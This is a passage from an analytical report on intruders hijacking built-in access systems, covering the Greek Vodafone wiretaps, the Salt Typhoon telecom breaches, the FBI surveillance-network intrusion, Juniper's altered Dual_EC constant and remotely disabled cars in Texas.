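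The discovery owed a lot to luck. On 11 February, while Ericsson was still investigating, a routine upgrade by Vodafone happened to erase the rogue code from another of the tapped exchanges. If the intruders had tested their January update more carefully, routine upgrades might eventually have erased the whole program without anyone learning it had existed.

### How the evidence disappeared

Vodafone's technicians isolated the software on 7 March, and the next day the chief executive, Giorgos Koronias, ordered them to remove it. He later told a newspaper that the company had to react immediately. Leaving the software running would have let strangers go on listening to the prime minister, but the police could have used the live taps to find the shadow phones, which had to stay in contact with nearby antennas. The head of the Greek intelligence service told investigators that the removal "meant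 our hands were tied".

Prevelakis and Spinellis think the removal almost certainly alerted the intruders. But the timeline printed with their article records no calls by the shadow phones after 4 March, the day Ericsson informed Vodafone. The intruders may have received a warning before Koronias gave his order, or they may have noticed engineers examining the exchanges. The timing could also be a coincidence, and it is unclear whether the timeline covers calls that the phones received.

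Investigators lost other evidence through ordinary housekeeping:

- The exchanges' logs of commands might have shown when the intruders installed the software, but Vodafone kept them for only five days, because they shared limited storage with billing data.
- In July 2005 Vodafone upgraded two of the three servers through which staff reached the exchange management system. This wiped the records of who had logged in, and Vodafone had made no backups, although its own policy required them.
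- Vodafone kept visitor sign-in books for six months. It then destroyed those for the period of the faulty update, although the investigation was under way.

The visitor books might have been especially useful. According to a Greek state report, the last person to enter the exchange before the text messages failed had a visitor's badge. One of the tapped exchanges stood on the grounds of Intracom, a Greek company that had written software for Ericsson's exchanges for fifteen years. Visitors to that exchange also had to pass Intracom's gate, but the gate's records did not cover visits by Intracom's own employees.

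The authorities did not do much better. Koronias took the matter to the prime minister's office and the minister of public order on 10 March, but nobody directly informed ADAE, which had the technical expertise. The police could have impounded Vodafone's equipment, but they seem to have worried about disrupting the network. Instead, they interviewed employees and relied on information from Vodafone. The government told the public nothing until a press conference on 2 February 2006, almost eleven months after the discovery.

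### The fines

In December 2006 ADAE fined Vodafone €76 million after finding that the company had failed to protect its network adequately (The Independent, *Vodafone fined £50m for wiretaps*). According to the digital-rights association EDRi, ADAE also blamed Vodafone for obstructing the investigation and failing to report the software. Vodafone called the fine "illegal, unfair and baseless" and promised to fight it (Middleton 2006, *Vodafone Greece fined Eur76m over tapping scandal*). In October 2007 Greece's telecoms regulator fined the company another €19.1 million for breaching privacy rules (Belic 2007, *Vodafone Hellas fined over tapping*).

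In *The Greek wiretapping scandal and the false promise of intelligence cooperation*, Papageorgiou (2019) reports that the €76 million fine later became €50 million, and cites a 2013 Greek news report that ADAE had reimposed the fine.

Prevelakis and Spinellis criticized the authorities for turning the victims of a break-in into defendants. They argued that this encourages phone companies to hide such incidents and makes their employees less willing to help investigators. Their argument is reasonable against punishing a company for being attacked, but less persuasive against penalizing it for failing to report the attack, since companies that expect no such penalty also have a reason to keep quiet.

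### The death of Costas Tsalikidis

On 9 March 2005, the day after Koronias ordered the software removed, Costas Tsalikidis's mother found him dead in his apartment. He was 38 and the head of network planning at Vodafone Greece. The police treated his death as a suicide, but his family has never accepted this.

The timing of Tsalikidis's death and the nature of his job made many people suspect a link to the wiretaps. He had been responsible for accepting Ericsson's software on Vodafone's behalf and met Ericsson's representatives every month. His fiancée testified that about a month before his death, he told her that leaving the company was "a matter of life and death". None of this shows whether he had helped the intruders, had discovered them or knew nothing about them. When Prevelakis and Spinellis wrote their account, nobody had established that he was involved.

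An Athens prosecutor closed the case in June 2006. He found no sign of a crime against Tsalikidis but described the death as causally linked to the wiretapping. In 2012 the family submitted new expert reports criticizing the original autopsy, and the authorities reopened the case and exhumed the body. Laboratories found no poison or drugs but warned that any traces could have disappeared over the years. A pathology laboratory found a broken bone in the neck, which can be a sign of strangulation, but could not tell whether it had broken before or after death. Two of the three coroners concluded that the cause of death was unclear. In June 2014 the prosecutor closed the case again without discussing these findings.

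The family took Greece to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled in *Case of Tsalikidis and Others v. Greece* (2017) that Greece had violated the right to life by failing to investigate the death adequately. The court considered suicide "only one of the possible explanations" and criticized the prosecutor for leaving obvious contradictions unexplained. It did not decide how Tsalikidis had died, and the family had not accused the Greek state of killing him. Fox Business reported in *European court rules against Greece over wiretap death* that Greece had to pay the relatives €50,000 in damages plus costs.

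Greek prosecutors opened a third investigation the same month. The Greek news site The Press Project headlined its article about the investigation *Tsalikidis doubtful suicide has been deemed a murder*. Even if prosecutors reached that conclusion, it would be their assessment, not a court's verdict.

### The case against American intelligence

Many Greeks suspected the United States from the start. At the 2006 press conference, ministers said the shadow phones had used four antennas in central Athens whose combined coverage included the US embassy. That was weak evidence, because the antennas covered much else too.

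ADAE later found a more direct connection to the embassy. According to The Intercept, somebody moved the SIM card from one of the shadow phones to a handset registered to the embassy. Neos Kosmos instead reports that somebody put an embassy SIM card in a shadow phone. Both accounts report calls to the embassy's main number, its Marine guard and its FBI office. This suggests that someone with access to an embassy phone also had one of the shadow phones at some point, but it doesn't identify who wrote or installed the software.

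In February 2015 a Greek investigating magistrate issued an arrest warrant on an espionage charge for William Basil, a former US embassy employee whom Greek and American journalists identify as a CIA officer. The main public evidence concerns four phones from a shop in Piraeus, the port of Athens. According to Greek Reporter's *Warrant Issued for Former US Embassy Employee on Greek Wiretapping Scandal* (2015), the magistrate had concluded that Basil bought them in June 2004 and that three of them became shadow phones. Later accounts say that his wife bought them on his behalf and that all four were shadow phones. Neos Kosmos reports that the shop's manager identified her as the buyer, but The Intercept quotes a weaker statement from the manager, that she "is known" to the store.

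Basil had left Greece long before the warrant. A cousin told reporters that he would never have spied on a country he loved. According to Statewatch's *Greece*, a prosecutor proposed in October 2016 that he stand trial for spying, when his whereabouts were unknown. Such an accusation is well short of proof, and Papageorgiou still described the perpetrators as unknown in 2019.

The Intercept and Kathimerini reported a broader allegation from an unnamed former senior US intelligence official, who said the NSA had installed the taps with the Greek government's secret approval, to watch for terrorists during the Olympics. According to the official, the agency had promised to switch the taps off afterwards and did so, but it left the equipment in place and later switched it on again without telling the Greeks, the US ambassador or the CIA's chief in Athens.

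Some of the evidence supports this account. The account roughly matches ADAE's finding that the intruders removed some software in late September and installed more within a week. According to NSA documents leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden, the agency's hackers worked "against Greek communications providers" before the Games, although the published passage doesn't name Vodafone. A former Greek official told Kathimerini that the claim of government approval "makes sense", but did not confirm it.

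Other parts of the unnamed official's account fit the documented record less well. The official said the Greeks had discovered the taps and traced their signals to the embassy, but the discovery began with undelivered text messages, and investigators never had the chance to locate the live phones. The NSA and the CIA declined to comment. A former NSA deputy director said he "couldn't say" whether the agency had been involved.

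Two journalists also describe a commercial theory in a sidebar to *The Athens Affair*, in which the suspect is Intracom. The company had the necessary expertise and large contracts with a state-controlled phone company, and it might have wanted to know whether the new government would cancel the contracts. The theory is based on motive and opportunity, with no direct evidence, and Prevelakis and Spinellis neither endorse nor reject it.

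If the unnamed official's account is right, the Greek government had secretly approved the first taps. The hijack would then have begun when an ally kept using its access after the permission ended. The Greek authorities would have had no way to confirm that the taps were off, because they had let the NSA work without the records that a lawful system keeps.

### The function, the audits or an insider?

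Commentators have blamed the affair on the interception software, poor auditing and an insider. These explanations could all be true, because they account for different parts of what happened.

IT World Canada's *A case of wiretapping gone awry* blamed the wiretap software because "anything the good guys can do, the bad guys can do, too". The technical record largely supports this. The intruders did not write their own program for copying calls, because the RES was already in the exchange and their patches turned it on. Ericsson's managing director in Greece also testified that the rogue software had made the taps possible by activating the RES.

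But the intruders could change almost anything in the exchange. With that much skill and access, they could perhaps have written the copying function themselves, or misused another feature that adds a party to a call, such as conference calling. This would have taken more code and testing, and they made a serious mistake even with the RES to build on. Removing the RES would probably have made the operation harder and riskier, but it might not have prevented it.

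Poor auditing best explains why the taps lasted seven months. Prevelakis and Spinellis think the absence of the IMS helped the intruders escape detection. Without it there were no two lists to compare, but I would put less weight on this than they do.

Vodafone had no lawful taps, so an auditor could have known without a second list that the number of active taps should be zero. But the intruders had kept their targets out of the exchange's official register, so even if the IMS had been installed, comparing its list with the register might have revealed nothing wrong. Koronias similarly told investigators that the rogue software worked whether or not the lawful interception system was active.

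The auditors needed records that the intruders could not alter from inside the exchange. Vodafone already had some, including stored dumps that contained the target numbers for months before anyone looked. Call records might also have revealed that certain prepaid phones received a call whenever a minister was on the line. Phone companies already ran this kind of analysis for marketing.

An insider would help to explain how the software got into the exchanges. ADAE concluded in 2006 that help from people inside Vodafone had been "absolutely necessary" at certain stages, according to Neos Kosmos. The Register's *Greek mobile wiretap scandal unpicked* also says the intruders probably had physical access to control terminals at several exchanges. Prevelakis and Spinellis agree that an insider would have made the early stages much easier, but they found no conclusive evidence of one and think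 the intruders could have worked remotely. The necessary programming skills were also available outside Vodafone, among Intracom's many current and former developers. Vodafone erased or destroyed the login records and visitor books that might have settled the question.

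## Intercept systems reached through networks: Salt Typhoon and the FBI breach

Greek investigators worked out how the Vodafone taps functioned but never proved who ran them. In the Salt Typhoon case, the US government blames hackers working for the Chinese state, but only part of what they did inside the wiretap systems is public. The hackers broke into American phone companies and copied data connected with court-ordered surveillance. In February 2026 the FBI noticed an intruder in one of its own networks, which holds results of its surveillance.

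### What the US government has confirmed

In October 2024 the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) announced they were investigating break-ins at commercial telecommunications companies by hackers affiliated with China. The FBI had spotted the activity, and the two agencies had warned the affected companies.

They gave more detail on 13 November. CISA (2024) and the FBI said that the hackers had compromised the networks of "multiple" companies and had:

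- stolen customers' call records;
- compromised the private communications of "a limited number of individuals", most of them involved in government or politics;
- copied some data that was "subject to U.S. law enforcement requests" backed by court orders.

The last item is the firmest public evidence that Salt Typhoon obtained surveillance data, but its wording is vague. It could refer only to calls and call data that the carriers had collected for the police, or also to records of the requests themselves. The agencies did not say which system the hackers copied the information from, how they entered the networks or whether they started any taps of their own. The agencies expected to learn more as the investigation continued.

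In December 2024 the White House put the number of victims at nine companies, which it did not name. Brendan Carr, the chairman of the FCC, later said there were "at least eight", citing the intelligence agencies.

*Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), an advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI that agencies from twelve other countries also signed, is the most detailed official account of the hackers' methods. The agencies say the campaign had begun by 2021 and link it to several Chinese companies, including three they name, that sell cyber services to China's military and Ministry of State Security. They believe the stolen data could let Chinese intelligence track targets' communications and movements around the world.

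The advisory covers hotels, transport companies and military networks as well as American phone companies. It describes activity that "partially overlaps" with what security firms call Salt Typhoon. This makes it good evidence of how these hackers usually work, but it can't establish what happened at any particular carrier.

### From one router to the next

The hackers concentrated on routers, the machines that pass traffic between networks. They mostly broke in through flaws the manufacturers had already disclosed, and the agencies had not seen them use any previously unknown flaws. One flaw in Cisco's router software let a stranger bypass the login on the administrators' web page and create a new administrator account. The hackers commonly combined it with a second flaw that gave them full control of the router. Another Cisco flaw on the agencies' list had been public since 2018.

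Once inside a router, the hackers looked for passwords to other routers. Engineers at large companies often log in to routers through a central server that checks their passwords. In one attempt the advisory describes, the hackers used the router's own diagnostic tool to record this login traffic, saved the recording on the router and then sent it to an outside computer.

The login traffic was encrypted, but in at least one case the router's settings contained the key in an easily decoded form. Anyone with the recording and the settings could have decrypted the traffic and read the passwords of senior network administrators. In this example, defenders stopped the hackers before they could go further.

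The hackers often got into devices with less effort because both the username and the password were "cisco". They also moved between companies over the direct links that carriers maintain with one another and with large customers, so a router at a firm of no interest to Chinese intelligence could still help them reach another company's network.

A congressional inquiry has since found that three Chinese state-owned telecom firms had kept equipment, data center space and network connections in the United States, according to *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026). One of their networks appeared in the routes to Salt Typhoon's servers. Traffic could therefore have passed through that network, but the finding doesn't show that the firm knew about the hacking.

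Like the intruders in Athens, the hackers tampered with the equipment's records, deleting logs or switching logging off. They sent traffic through tunnels that made their commands appear to come from inside the network. They also broke into mail servers and administrators' accounts to find out whether anyone had noticed them.

The agencies advise a company to find out how far an intrusion extends before removing any of it, and then to remove everything at once, because a partial cleanup can warn the hackers and give them time to hide elsewhere. Vodafone Greece faced the same problem on a few exchanges, while an American carrier may have to search a whole national network and its connections to other companies.

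### What the press and the carriers added

Journalists named the companies first, and some of the companies later identified themselves. In October 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* identified Verizon, AT&T and Lumen among the victims. According to an FCC summary, the newspaper reported that the hackers may have spent "months or longer" in the infrastructure that carriers use to answer lawful wiretap requests. The *Washington Post* reported that the hackers may have extracted data from Verizon by reconfiguring its Cisco routers. The hackers also targeted the phones of leading politicians, including Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate.

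The carriers described a narrower intrusion. AT&T acknowledged the attack in a late December 2024 statement, quoted in Fortune's *AT&T says its network is now clear after Salt Typhoon hack* (2024). The company said that China had targeted "a small number of individuals of foreign intelligence interest", that it had notified people where required, and that it no longer detected state hackers in its networks. T-Mobile said it had noticed suspicious activity on its routers and expelled the attackers before they reached any customer data.

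These accounts may be accurate, but they depend on what each company could detect, and the hackers routinely deleted logs. American officials were less confident at the time, saying they did not know how many Americans had been targeted and could not predict how long it would take to remove the hackers from the country's networks. China has repeatedly denied any involvement.

### Were the wiretap systems the way in?

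Early reports suggested that the hackers had entered through the wiretap systems. Axios' *What you need to know about the Salt Typhoon hack* said they "reportedly gained access" to Verizon, AT&T and Lumen by exploiting the carriers' systems for lawful wiretaps, and that the affair appeared to confirm what critics had always said about built-in access.

Other accounts from the same weeks were more cautious. Schneier (2024), in *China Possibly Hacking US "Lawful Access" Backdoor*, wrote only that the hackers "might have accessed" the wiretap systems. He guessed from the wording of the *Wall Street Journal*'s article that they had attacked one of the firms that handle wiretap requests between the government and the carriers. The official statement in November does not rule this out, but it says the hackers broke into the phone companies' own networks.

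Later evidence makes it more likely that the hackers broke into the networks first and reached the wiretap systems from there. The flaws that the NSA, CISA and FBI told companies to fix first are all in ordinary network equipment: routers, firewalls and remote-access devices. Defense One (2025) reported that the hackers hit at least nine American providers, along with some of the systems those providers use to handle court-authorized wiretap requests. Defense-Aerospace's *FBI Reveals Salt Typhoon's Multi-Year Campaign That Breached Telecom Carriers*, a weaker source, also describes intrusions that reached these systems.

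This is not conclusive, because the agencies' list of flaws is incomplete and they called the hackers' first points of entry "a critical information gap". The hackers could have entered one carrier through its wiretap system and reached another carrier's wiretap system only after getting into its network some other way. But the claim that wiretap systems were the usual way in comes from early reports based on anonymous sources, and none of the later official findings support it.

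The difference affects how much blame CALEA deserves. If the hackers got in through the wiretap systems, the law's requirements made the carriers easier to break into. If they found those systems only after getting in, the carriers would have been just as easy to break into without CALEA, but the law had put an especially valuable target inside their networks.

### Did the hackers run wiretaps?

The hackers could have obtained private conversations in at least two ways. They could have added a target to a carrier's wiretap system and had it copy the target's calls, much as the intruders in Athens used Ericsson's software. Or they could have copied the traffic at a router without using the wiretap system.

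Many routers can send a copy of everything that passes through one connection to another destination. Engineers use this function, called port mirroring, to diagnose faults. NSA, CISA and FBI found that the hackers had turned it on in some intrusions and built tunnels to carry traffic elsewhere. The hackers had also recorded the traffic of particular customers of internet providers. Modern phone networks also send calls as packets of data, so port mirroring might work on calls too, though a hacker would still have to pick out the right ones and deal with any encryption.

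The November statement confirms that the hackers compromised some people's communications, but it does not say that they used the wiretap systems to do it. It also confirms that they copied information covered by court orders, which they could have done without activating a wiretap. The public evidence is therefore stronger for the theft of this information than for use of the wiretap function.

So as far as anyone outside the investigation can tell, Salt Typhoon was a less complete hijack than the Vodafone Greece case. A carrier with reliable activation logs could check whether its system had run any taps without an order. But a hacker with enough control over the system might have altered those logs, and carriers have an interest in keeping the results of any such check private.

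### What a list of wiretap targets is worth

Jamil Jaffer, a former White House national security official, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the breach could be "a counterintelligence failure of the highest order". Counterintelligence, the work of finding and stopping foreign spies, depends on the spies not knowing who is under suspicion.

Suppose a Chinese intelligence officer has five secret contacts in the United States, and one contact's phone number appears in a stolen list of wiretaps. The officer now knows that American investigators suspect that contact, and can stop the meetings or help the contact leave the country. The officer might instead have the contact keep talking on the tapped phone to feed false information to the FBI. If the list also gives the date the tap began, the Chinese service can look for the mistake that exposed the contact.

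The other four numbers are not on the list. Their absence is also useful information, but it is less reliable, because the FBI might be tapping those people through another carrier or following them without a wiretap.

A carrier's records usually don't include the reason for a police wiretap, because the court gives the carrier a redacted order. The redaction protects the investigation from a curious employee, but not from a foreign intelligence service, which can recognize its own agents' phone numbers in the records and guess why they are being tapped.

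The official statement does not establish that Salt Typhoon obtained any list of targets. But even a partial theft would be useful. If a carrier collected a file of call data under a court order, the file shows that the person whose calls it records is a target, even if it does not include the order. The FBI would then have to doubt later evidence from that person's phone, since it could not know whether someone had warned the target.

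### The breach of the FBI's own network

A lawful wiretap gives attackers a second target, because the carrier sends a copy of the data to the police. On 17 February 2026 the FBI noticed abnormal log entries on its Digital Collection System Network, which it uses to manage wiretaps and other surveillance. Security Boulevard's *FBI is Investigating the 'Sophisticated' Hack of Its Surveillance System* describes the notice sent to Congress, which the Associated Press obtained.

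According to the notice, the system was unclassified but held "returns from legal process", which companies hand over in response to legal demands. The notice's examples were results from pen registers, which record the numbers a phone dials, and trap-and-trace devices, which record the numbers that call it. Neither records the conversation. The system also held personal information about the people the FBI was investigating.

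The FBI's network could be a better source for a foreign intelligence service than a carrier's records, because a carrier's records reveal only the surveillance of its own customers, while the FBI collects data from many companies and links it to the subjects of its cases. The public descriptions cover what the system contained, but not how much of it the intruder saw or copied.

The FBI told Congress that the hacker had relied on sophisticated techniques to get past the bureau's security controls, including the use of a commercial internet provider's infrastructure. This could mean that the hacker broke into a provider with a trusted connection to the FBI, or only that the hacker sent the attack through a provider's equipment to disguise where it came from. If the hacker did break into such a provider, a weakness at a private company helped expose the government's end of the wiretap process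 as well.

The FBI later deemed the breach a "major incident", according to Bloomberg Law's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a 'Major Incident'* (2026). By then the FBI had opened a criminal investigation and begun to strengthen its security. Politico reported that CISA, the NSA and the White House had joined the inquiry.

The notice did not name the hacker. China is an obvious suspect because Salt Typhoon had attacked internet providers and had already taken surveillance data. Security Boulevard points out that Russian state groups have also broken into government networks through commercial providers. The method is therefore a reason to investigate both countries, but it is weak evidence against either.

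### The security ruling that lasted ten months

In January 2025, five days before a new administration took office, the FCC ruled over two dissents that CALEA requires carriers to secure their networks.

The FCC thought a carrier would be unlikely to meet this duty unless it limited each employee's access according to their job, replaced default passwords, required stronger ones and asked for a second proof of identity at login. A carrier that failed to fix known flaws would also appear to be breaking the law. These basic precautions closely match the weaknesses listed in the later advisory, including default passwords.

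At the same time, the agency also proposed rules that would have required carriers, broadcasters, satellite operators and other communications companies to write cybersecurity plans and certify every year that they were following them.

In February 2025, three trade associations representing wireless, cable and broadband companies asked the agency to withdraw the ruling. They argued that carriers had already strengthened their networks voluntarily. Some, for example, had blocked unnecessary outgoing connections and imposed stricter terms on suppliers. Some had also shared signs of the attack with federal investigators, who used them to help other companies find and remove the hackers. The associations promised more such cooperation, including a new center for exchanging information about threats.

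They also said that private companies alone could not defend themselves against state hackers with "unlimited resources". This is a fair point about the most advanced attacks, but it is less convincing about this campaign, since hackers don't need unlimited resources to exploit a flaw from 2018 or to log in with "cisco" as both the username and the password.

On 20 November 2025 the FCC (2025) voted two to one to rescind the January ruling. The majority relied partly on CALEA's reference to a carrier's "switching premises" and partly on the meaning of "interception". In January the FCC had reasoned that the Act had to cover hackers as well as police, because early drafts covered only "lawfully authorized" interception and Congress had removed those words. The majority answered that the kind of data matters more. Most courts have held that a person intercepts a communication only by acquiring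 it in transit, so stealing stored data doesn't count as interception.

If the majority is right, CALEA's security sentence probably does not cover much of what Salt Typhoon took, because the stolen call records, at least, appear to be stored data. This may be the correct reading of a 1994 law, but it means the law protects a conversation during the call and does little to protect the records that remain afterwards.

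The majority also objected that the ruling gave carriers no guidance on which weaknesses to fix first and imposed the same duties on small companies as on large ones. Carr said intelligence officials had warned him before the January vote that such a measure would discourage companies from cooperating. That is a real risk if companies fear that anything they tell the government will become evidence against them.

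In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, Gomez replied that the voluntary approach had already failed. She noted that the majority's order listed carriers' cybersecurity duties under other laws, but those duties had not dealt with the weaknesses Salt Typhoon used. In her view, the attack had shown how little incentive companies have to fix such problems. She proposed that the commissioners write more precise rules together after asking for public comment, but her colleagues declined.

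Her proposal would have answered the majority's complaints about vagueness and haste. Instead, the agency also dropped the draft rules from January, which it had never formally published, so the public comment period never began. The carriers may well have improved their defenses since the attack, but without a common standard or a duty to report results, outsiders have little to judge them by except the companies' own descriptions.

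### Advice to use encryption

In December 2024, independently of the FCC, CISA joined the NSA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, Canada and New Zealand in publishing technical guidance on protecting communications networks (CISA, 2024). The same month, CISA advised senior officials and politicians to use only end-to-end encrypted communications, such as the messaging app Signal.

With end-to-end encryption, only the devices of the people in the conversation hold the keys, so a hacker who controls the phone company's routers or wiretap system can copy the messages but can't read them. This would have limited the theft of private communications described in the November statement. It would have done little about the theft of call records, because carriers still keep records of ordinary calls and text messages. It also doesn't help someone whose phone the hackers have broken into.

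The advice was sensible, but such encryption also defeats lawful wiretaps, the problem the government had hoped to prevent with the Clipper chip. The government was now recommending it to its own leaders because it could not promise to keep foreign spies out of the phone network.

### The report that CISA withheld

CISA received a warning about the phone networks more than two years before the Salt Typhoon attacks became public. *U.S. Telecommunications Insecurity 2022*, a study that outside experts completed for the agency in June 2022, found "major structural vulnerabilities" and described the situation as "perilous". The study also said it was not yet widely understood how easily American networks could be compromised from anywhere in the world.

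The report was unclassified, but CISA marked it for official use only. Senator Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, says in *Wyden Calls for Release of Unclassified Report on National Security Threats* (2025) that he began asking for its release in July 2022. CISA let his staff read it at the agency's office in 2023 but refused to give Congress a copy.

Wyden then tried to force CISA to release the report. He blocked a quick confirmation of the nominee to lead the agency, and on 28 July 2025 the Senate unanimously passed his bill requiring publication. The next day CISA said it planned to release the report, according to Communications Daily's *CISA Plans to Release 2022 Report on US Telecom Vulnerabilities* (2025). The bill still needed House approval. In November, Wyden and another senator, Mark Warner, complained in a letter that the report was still secret (Office of Sen. Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Warner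 Demand Release of CISA Report*).

A CISA spokeswoman responded that the agency was committed to transparency. She added that the report dated from the previous administration and concerned vulnerabilities going back to the mid-1990s, as quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *Dem lawmakers renew calls for release of delayed telecom security report* (2025). Vulnerabilities that old are still a risk if nobody has fixed them.

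A lawsuit made the report's contents public a year later. Gallagher (2026), in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*, reviewed the report for Bloomberg News and found that CISA had resisted pressure to publish it and had not acted on its findings. Gallagher quotes a statement from Wyden that publishing it in 2022 would have given Congress enough time to impose security standards and prevent the hacks.

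That claim is probably too strong. NSA, CISA and FBI trace the campaign back to at least 2021, so some of the break-ins may have happened before the report. Congress would also have had to pass a law, and the carriers would have had to implement it, within about two years.

The report's findings also only partly match the attack. One of the weaknesses it identified is in SS7, an old set of rules that phone networks use to exchange the information needed to connect calls and deliver text messages. A former official told Gallagher that Salt Typhoon had used SS7 for some early reconnaissance, but this official and another said the hackers had not used it to get into the American networks. Fixing SS7 would therefore have left the routers open, although a broader law on basic security might have covered both.

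## Other built-in controls taken over by intruders

Intruders have replaced an access system's key with their own and have used built-in controls to shut equipment down, though neither is known to have happened in the wiretap cases. From 2012 to 2015 the American company Juniper Networks unknowingly shipped firewall software in which somebody had changed one constant, which probably let the intruders decrypt customers' traffic. In three other cases, people took over remote-management systems and disabled cars, satellite modems and laptops.

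### A generator with a hidden key

Encryption needs keys that nobody can guess, so devices produce them with a random number generator. A typical generator keeps a secret number, its "state", and calculates a stream of random-looking values from it. An eavesdropper who learns the state can predict every later value, including the keys.

Dual_EC is a generator of this kind. The NSA designed it, and NIST included it in a 2006 standard. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2018), the journal version of a paper presented in 2016, explains its weakness. Dual_EC works with points on an elliptic curve, which are pairs of numbers that satisfy a certain equation. A computer can easily "multiply" a point by a whole number to get another point on the curve, but nobody knows a practical way to find the whole number from the two points.

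The generator uses two fixed, public points, P and Q. If s is the state and x( ) means the first coordinate of a point, each step calculates:

- output = x(s × Q)
- next state = x(s × P)

An eavesdropper who sees the output can work out the point s × Q, but not s. Now suppose the eavesdropper also knows a number d for which P = d × Q. Multiplying the point by d gives:

d × (s × Q) = s × (d × Q) = s × P

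The first coordinate of s × P is the next state, so the eavesdropper can calculate everything the generator will produce from then on.

Whoever chooses Q can easily arrange to know d. Anyone else would have to solve a problem whose solution would break elliptic-curve cryptography in general. The number d therefore works like an escrowed key, but nobody can tell from Q whether anyone holds it. Two Microsoft cryptographers, Shumow and Ferguson, pointed out this possibility in 2007.

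In practice the generator leaves out 2 of the 32 bytes of each output value. The eavesdropper has to try 65,536 (2^16) possibilities for the missing bytes, which is easy for a computer. If the eavesdropper sees fewer than about 26 of the 32 bytes, the search becomes infeasible.

### How Juniper's firewalls exposed the output

Juniper's NetScreen firewalls also ran virtual private networks (VPNs), encrypted connections companies use to link offices and remote staff over the internet. In October 2008 Juniper released a version of ScreenOS, the firewalls' software, that used Dual_EC with Juniper's own Q instead of the standard's.

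The eavesdropper also needs to see Dual_EC's raw output. Juniper said in 2013 that ScreenOS only fed this output into a second generator, whose results the firewall then used. But Checkoway and colleagues reconstructed the program from the published firmware and found that the second generator never ran. It was supposed to run while a counter was at 31 or less. The Dual_EC step used the same counter and had just set it to 32, so the program returned the raw Dual_EC output instead.

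An accredited laboratory had certified the software without noticing this. Several experienced researchers also missed it, even though they knew the routine probably had a bug, until another researcher spotted the shared counter.

The 2008 release also changed how the firewall set up a VPN connection. Each side sends the other a "nonce", a random number meant to be used only once, and an eavesdropper can read the first one. Juniper lengthened its nonces from 20 bytes, which would have been too short for the attack, to 32. The researchers know of no security benefit from going beyond 20. The firewall also began preparing nonces in advance, usually before it generated the secret number for the same connection. An eavesdropper could therefore read the nonce, calculate the generator's state and predict the secret number.

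The researchers tested this on a firewall they had bought. They installed a Q for which they knew d, recorded three VPN connections with different settings, and decrypted each one using only its own traffic. Some settings would have stopped them, such as an older type of connection in which both ends shared a strong password, but many companies used weak passwords.

### The swapped constant

By September 2012, an intruder had gained the ability to edit Juniper's source code and had replaced Q. The intruder also changed the expected answer in a self-test that would otherwise have failed. Everything else the attack needed had been in the software since 2008.

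Juniper then built the altered code into its official releases and distributed them to customers. Checking whether an update came from Juniper would not have exposed the change, because the updates did come from Juniper. Testing the firewalls from outside could not reveal it either, because the new output looked just as random as the old.

Juniper found the change in an internal code review and announced it on 17 December 2015, more than three years after the first altered release. It also announced that somebody had added a fixed password that gave administrator access to the firewalls. The password was in the software by April 2013 and was apparently unrelated to the change of Q.

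Juniper first issued an update that only restored its old Q. It committed to removing Dual_EC after the press covered the researchers' findings. The update could not protect VPN traffic that an eavesdropper had already recorded. Checkoway and colleagues do not say how many firewalls were affected, and Juniper has declined to give further details of the intrusion.

Juniper's intruder brought a different key, a danger that the debate over Clipper had largely missed. Clipper's designers concentrated on protecting the escrowed keys, with two agencies, safes and pairs of officers. The same precautions around Juniper's d, if anyone held it, would not have helped. The intruder also had to change very little, mainly one number, whereas the intruders in Athens needed the equivalent of about 6,500 lines of code to misuse an existing wiretap function.

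Checkoway and colleagues argue that anyone who proposes a new exceptional access system should have to show that intruders could not subvert it in this way. The demand is reasonable, but Juniper's software officially had no access key, so nobody was guarding the constant, which made it an easier target than a deliberate access system might be.

### What nobody has proved about Juniper

In September 2013 the *New York Times*, drawing on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, strongly implied that the NSA had deliberately made Dual_EC breakable. NIST then withdrew its recommendation of the generator. But even if the NSA knew the d for the Q in the standard, that number would not have worked on Juniper's firewalls, which used a different Q.

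Juniper has never explained how it produced its Q. If it used a sound method, nobody knew d, and the firewalls became vulnerable to this attack only when the intruder replaced the constant. If somebody chose Q and kept d, that person could have decrypted some customers' traffic from 2008 on, and the 2012 intruder took over an access system that already existed. The cryptographer Matthew Green, a member of the research team, cautiously called the generator "potentially backdoored" in his blog, Cryptography Engineering (2015).

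The 2008 changes look suspicious together because all five arrived in one release, and the attack needed four of them and was easier with the fifth. But as far as the researchers know, Juniper's own engineers made the changes. They had followed the standard advice of the time, such as using a certified generator and passing its output through a second one. Reusing a counter by mistake is an ordinary programming error. Juniper's internal emails and source code history might show whether the weakness was intentional, but the company did not provide answers even when Congress held a hearing.

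The researchers could not identify the 2012 intruder either. They had no direct evidence that the intruder knew the matching d or decrypted anyone's traffic, though replacing Q would have made little sense otherwise.

### The Texas immobilizers

In early 2010 somebody hijacked a control designed to disable a product after it was sold, as an off-switch for AI chips would. Texas Auto Center, a dealership in Austin, sold cars to people who could not otherwise get credit. According to ABA Journal's *Rogue Repo Man Allegedly Disabled 100 Cars Remotely in Hack Attack*, these buyers agreed to have a device under the dashboard that could sound the horn or disable the ignition if they missed payments. Staff controlled the devices through Webtech Plus, a web service from Pay Technologies.

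That February the dealership laid off a 20-year-old employee and closed his account. Police said he got back in with a former colleague's password (Carlton, 2010, *Texan accused of disabling 100 cars over Internet*, Associated Press). A *Wired* article quoted in Schneier on Security's *Disabling Cars by Remote Control* says the intruder first searched for particular customers. He then found a list of all 1,100 customers whose cars had the device and started working through it alphabetically.

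He disabled more than 100 cars or set off their horns. Some owners were stranded at home or at work, lost wages and had to pay for tow trucks. The dealership initially blamed mechanical failure. The trouble stopped after about five days, when the dealership reset all its employees' passwords. Police arrested the former employee on 17 March and charged him with felony breach of computer security.

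This took almost no technical skill. The dealership had closed his account, but he used a colleague's password, and Webtech Plus had no way to verify who was entering it. The system also let a single account stop one car after another, including those of customers who had paid on time.

The victims of a hijacked off-switch notice immediately that something has stopped, but they may not know why. While the dealership was looking for a mechanical fault, the intruder could move on to the next name on the list.

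### Viasat's modems

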